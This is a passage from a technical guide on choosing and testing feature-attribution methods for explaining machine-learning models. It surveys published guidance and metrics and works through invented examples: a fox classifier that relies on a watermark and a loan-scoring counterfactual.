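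Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)*, last updated in March 2025, goes further in linking methods to purposes. In the chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar recommends local explanations for studying odd cases, such as the prediction with the largest error, and global methods for most other work on improving a model. To justify a single decision, he favours counterfactuals and plots of how the prediction changes with one feature, since both show the model's actual outputs. He considers LIME and SHAP less suitable when the stakes are high because they add a layer of estimation.

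In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) provide a bank of 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists may ask about the data, the set-up of the analysis, the training and the output. They found that existing tools leave important gaps. Looking beyond the output is sensible, because many of the faults that people hope to find with heatmaps begin in the data.

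### Choosing a metric and testing the candidates

A practitioner who wants to measure faithfulness must also choose a metric. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human participants and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. It classifies each group by the type of explanation, by how much the metric depends on the particular model and data, and by which of seven qualities the metric is meant to measure: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency or efficiency. The review is useful for finding which metrics exist for a given type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, but not for deciding which of two fidelity metrics to believe when they conflict.

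One minimum requirement is that a metric should rank methods in much the same order from image to image. Otherwise the winner on a test set may lose on the next photograph. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, check this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic borrowed from psychological testing:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

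Identical rankings give a value of 1, and random ones give about 0. Fresz and colleagues point out that a high value is necessary but not sufficient to show that a metric measures faithfulness. For example, ranking methods by file size would probably put occlusion ahead of integrated gradients on almost every image, even though file size has nothing to do with faithfulness.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, build this check into a procedure that users can run on their own data. They demonstrate it on ImageNet:

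1. Choose a simple comparison that every candidate has to beat. They used random scores.
2. Choose the metrics. They tried many on 64 images, dropped those with an alpha below 0.3, and kept only one of any group that gave nearly the same results.
3. Randomise the network's weights and discard every method whose maps stay too similar.
4. Run the remaining methods on a larger sample, in this case 256 images.
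5. Test whether each method does significantly better than the simple comparison.
6. Compare the best few in pairs, recording how often one beats the other, and take their cost into account.

Deep SHAP beat DeepLIFT on most metrics. Neither KernelSHAP nor Grad-CAM was clearly better, so Grad-CAM was kept because it needs much less computation. In the final comparison, Deep SHAP did better on some metrics and Grad-CAM on others, so the procedure ended with both methods. Gevaert and colleagues leave it to the developer to show both or save time by using Grad-CAM alone.

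Gevaert and colleagues make a strong case for repeating the work on each dataset. Deep SHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but lost to it on most images of handwritten digits. XRAI, a method that scores regions, passed the randomisation test on the digits but failed it on other datasets. The cut-offs are less settled, since a method failed the randomisation test with a rank correlation above 0.2 in the main study but above 0.05 in the ImageNet demonstration. Gevaert and colleagues call their guidelines exploratory.

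### Saliency cards, checklists and toolkits

Few practitioners will run a benchmark for every project. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a short standard document for each method, so that users can compare methods without reading all the papers. A card covers ten attributes:

- *How it works*: whether repeated runs give the same map, how much depends on the settings, what access it needs, how long it takes, and how directly a person can understand the scores.
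- *What it responds to*: changes to the input, to the class being explained, and to the model.
- *How people see it*: whether the map highlights only what is necessary, and whether its visual pattern matches the scores.

The dependence on settings can be dangerous. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a bone fracture that appears black on an X-ray. If a software vendor leaves the baseline for integrated gradients at black, the resulting map will show the fracture as having no importance.

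Sarpong and Commey write for researchers who publish attributions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices, and earlier results in this reference show how much each choice matters. All scores below are for the input (1, 1). The first row uses the model f = x₁ with two features that are always equal, and the other rows use the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂).

| Choice | Question | Effect of changing it |
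|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Shapley values: (½, 0) if interventional, (¼, ¼) if conditional |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated gradients: (2/3, 1/3) from (0, 0), (0.4, 0.1) from (0, 0.5) |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the input? | (2/3, 1/3) along a straight line, (1, 0) if x₁ moves first |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME: 0.018 for each cue with a width of 0.5, 0.490 with a width of 5 |
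| Conservation rule | How does credit pass down through the layers? | LRP: (0, 0) if biases keep their share, (¾, ¼) if they pass it on equally |

Their checklist has ten items. The first five are the model and output, the definition and display of the features, the reference, the value function or perturbations, and the path or sampling scheme. The other five are the axioms satisfied, the number of samples and their variability, a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and any known weaknesses that apply. Most papers that used Grad-CAM on vision transformers would have failed the checklist on the basic description alone.

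One of the checklist's examples, for integrated gradients on ResNet-50, reports an insertion area of 0.74. That number means little without the area for a random map or another method on the same images, and the checklist doesn't require either comparison. It also has no item on what decision the attribution is supposed to inform.

Software has made the calculations easy. Captum, a library for PyTorch, computes attributions with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, occlusion and many other methods, while the SHAP package focuses on Shapley values and their approximations. Quantus scores attributions already computed. Dembinsky and colleagues list 27 metrics for it, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it for the evaluation items on their checklist. OpenXAI supplies datasets, trained models and metrics for comparing methods, mainly on tabular data. The user must still choose the question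 and the baseline. A baseline of zero, for instance, is black if pixel values start at 0 but an average colour if the software has standardised them first.

### Where the advice conflicts

The guides broadly agree that no method is best for everyone and that the choice should depend on the purpose. They disagree about how useful a general ranking is. Based on their large LATEC comparison, Klein and colleagues suggest expected gradients as a first choice, while Gevaert and colleagues warn against applying results from one dataset to another. It seems reasonable to use a general ranking to draw up a shortlist and tests on one's own data to choose from it.

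Axioms are another point of dispute. Sarpong and Commey describe an emerging preference in medicine and other high-stakes uses for methods that satisfy completeness and sensitivity, including SHAP. But *Methods Overview* advises caution about SHAP in those settings, and Gevaert and colleagues found that methods with stronger theory did not reliably score better. The impossibility theorems also limit what a user can infer from a method that satisfies completeness. Axioms help rule out methods that can't answer the question, but they are less useful for choosing the best one.

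The guides even disagree on which tests measure faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey accept ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, but Gevaert and colleagues exclude it because it does not test the original network. Excluding it is right when the goal is to explain a particular model.

They also discard methods that fail the randomisation test, whereas Boggust and colleagues would let users who never compare models trade away sensitivity to the model. That seems too lenient, because someone who studies only one network still wants a map that depends on what that network learned.

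Some differences arise because users have different needs. A computational biologist interviewed by Boggust and colleagues wanted maps with few highlighted features, because co-workers had to check each one by hand. A developer of saliency methods wanted every relevant feature, to avoid missing a spurious one. A radiologist distrusted methods that give a different map on each run, while another developer hoped the variation would reveal several possible reasons for a prediction.

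Those nine interviews are the closest these guides come to testing whether guidance works. Eight of the nine participants had used saliency methods before, and all eight had chosen them partly because they were popular. With the cards, participants ranked the attributes by their needs and picked a method within minutes. But Boggust and colleagues did not check whether the new choices were better than the old ones. They could have done so by giving two groups the same faulty models, giving the cards to only one group, and counting the faults each group found.

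### A worked selection: does the classifier use a watermark?

Suppose a team has trained a ResNet-50 to find foxes in wildlife photographs. Someone notices that many of the fox pictures came from an agency that prints a small white logo in the bottom right corner. The numbers in this example are invented.

The question "Does the network look at the logo?" is too vague to test. A better version is "Would the network label more pictures of other animals as foxes if they carried the logo?", which specifies an output, a change and a set of images. Before explaining anything, the team counts the logos and finds them on 30% of the fox pictures and 1% of the rest. The network could therefore have learned to use the logo as a shortcut, but the count doesn't show whether it did.

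**Access.** The team has the weights and the training data, so, unlike many outside auditors, it can use any method.

The team rules out guided backpropagation because it tends to reproduce whatever is in the image. Grad-CAM is a poor fit because its grid for this network has only 7 by 7 cells, and the logo is barely larger than one cell. The team keeps occlusion, with a patch the size of the logo, and integrated gradients, which gives finer detail.

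The team also has to choose the right pictures. In the running example, let x₁ stand for a fox and x₂ for the logo. Removing the logo from a picture with both leaves the output at 1, but adding it to a picture with neither raises the output from 0 to 1. The team could therefore miss the shortcut if it looked only at pictures of foxes.

**Baseline.** With a black baseline, a white logo differs from the baseline as much as any pixels can, which may inflate its score. With a white one, it gets no credit at all. The team might think of using the same photograph without the logo. Every pixel outside the logo is then the same in both pictures and scores zero, and by completeness the logo's pixels add up to

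f(with logo) − f(without logo)

This total is sensible, but the team could get it without attribution by running the model twice. To keep the search open to other features, the team averages integrated gradients over 50 ordinary photographs without logos.

**A planted watermark.** The team can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, so it trains two sets of control networks, a step that is missing from the procedure of Gevaert and colleagues. As in Clark and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, the logo predicts the class in the first set but not in the second. After confirming by editing pictures that only the first set relies on the logo, the team tries both methods on other animals with the logo added:

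| Measurement | Networks that rely on the logo | Networks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients: share of attribution on the logo | 6% | 5% |
| Occlusion: fall in the "fox" logit when the patch covers the logo | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Integrated gradients barely distinguishes the two, as Clark and colleagues also found, so the team stops using it for this question. Occlusion passes, but the planted shortcut may be stronger than the one in the original network, so occlusion might still miss a weaker one.

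The team now intervenes directly by editing pictures and running the original network on them. As a control, it also pastes in the logo's pixels in shuffled order, which disturbs the image about as much without showing a logo.

| Edit | Pictures | Average change in the "fox" logit | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint out the logo | 200 foxes | −0.2 | 2 lost the label "fox" |
| Add the logo | 200 other animals | +3.1 | 76 became "fox" |
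| Add the shuffled pixels | The same 200 animals | +0.3 | 4 became "fox" |

The network uses the logo. Adding it to pictures of other animals makes the network classify 38% of them as foxes (95% confidence interval roughly 31% to 45%), while adding a shuffled version of the logo has little effect. If the only test had been to paint out the logo on fox pictures, the results would have suggested that the network didn't rely on it.

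**The report.** The checklist from Sarpong and Commey covers most of what the team should write down, but it needs the question and the intervention as well:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the logo make the network label other animals as foxes? |
| Model and output | ResNet-50, with its version and training set; "fox" logit and final label |
| Feature | The agency's logo, with its size and position |
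| Comparison | The same picture with and without the logo; shuffled pixels as a control |
| Methods tried | Occlusion, and integrated gradients with 50 baselines; results of both on the control networks |
| Finding | 76 of 200 labels changed, against 4 for the control |
| Limits | One logo in one position; no search for other shortcuts |

Recording which method failed saves the next team from trying it. After retraining the network on pictures without the logo, the team can repeat the same edits to check whether the problem is gone.

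### What a loan applicant needs instead

A rejected loan applicant who asks what to change has a different question, and the same steps lead to another method. Suppose a lender's score, with amounts in thousands, is

2 · min(income, 40) − 3 · debt

and approval takes 62 points. An applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 8 scores 56. Measured against a typical applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, Shapley values give income +20 and debt −9. Income has the larger score, but earning more would not help, because the formula ignores anything above 40.

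A counterfactual restricted to things the applicant can change gives usable advice, which is to pay off 2,000 of the debt. The lender can check this by rerunning the model with a debt of 6, which gives exactly 62.
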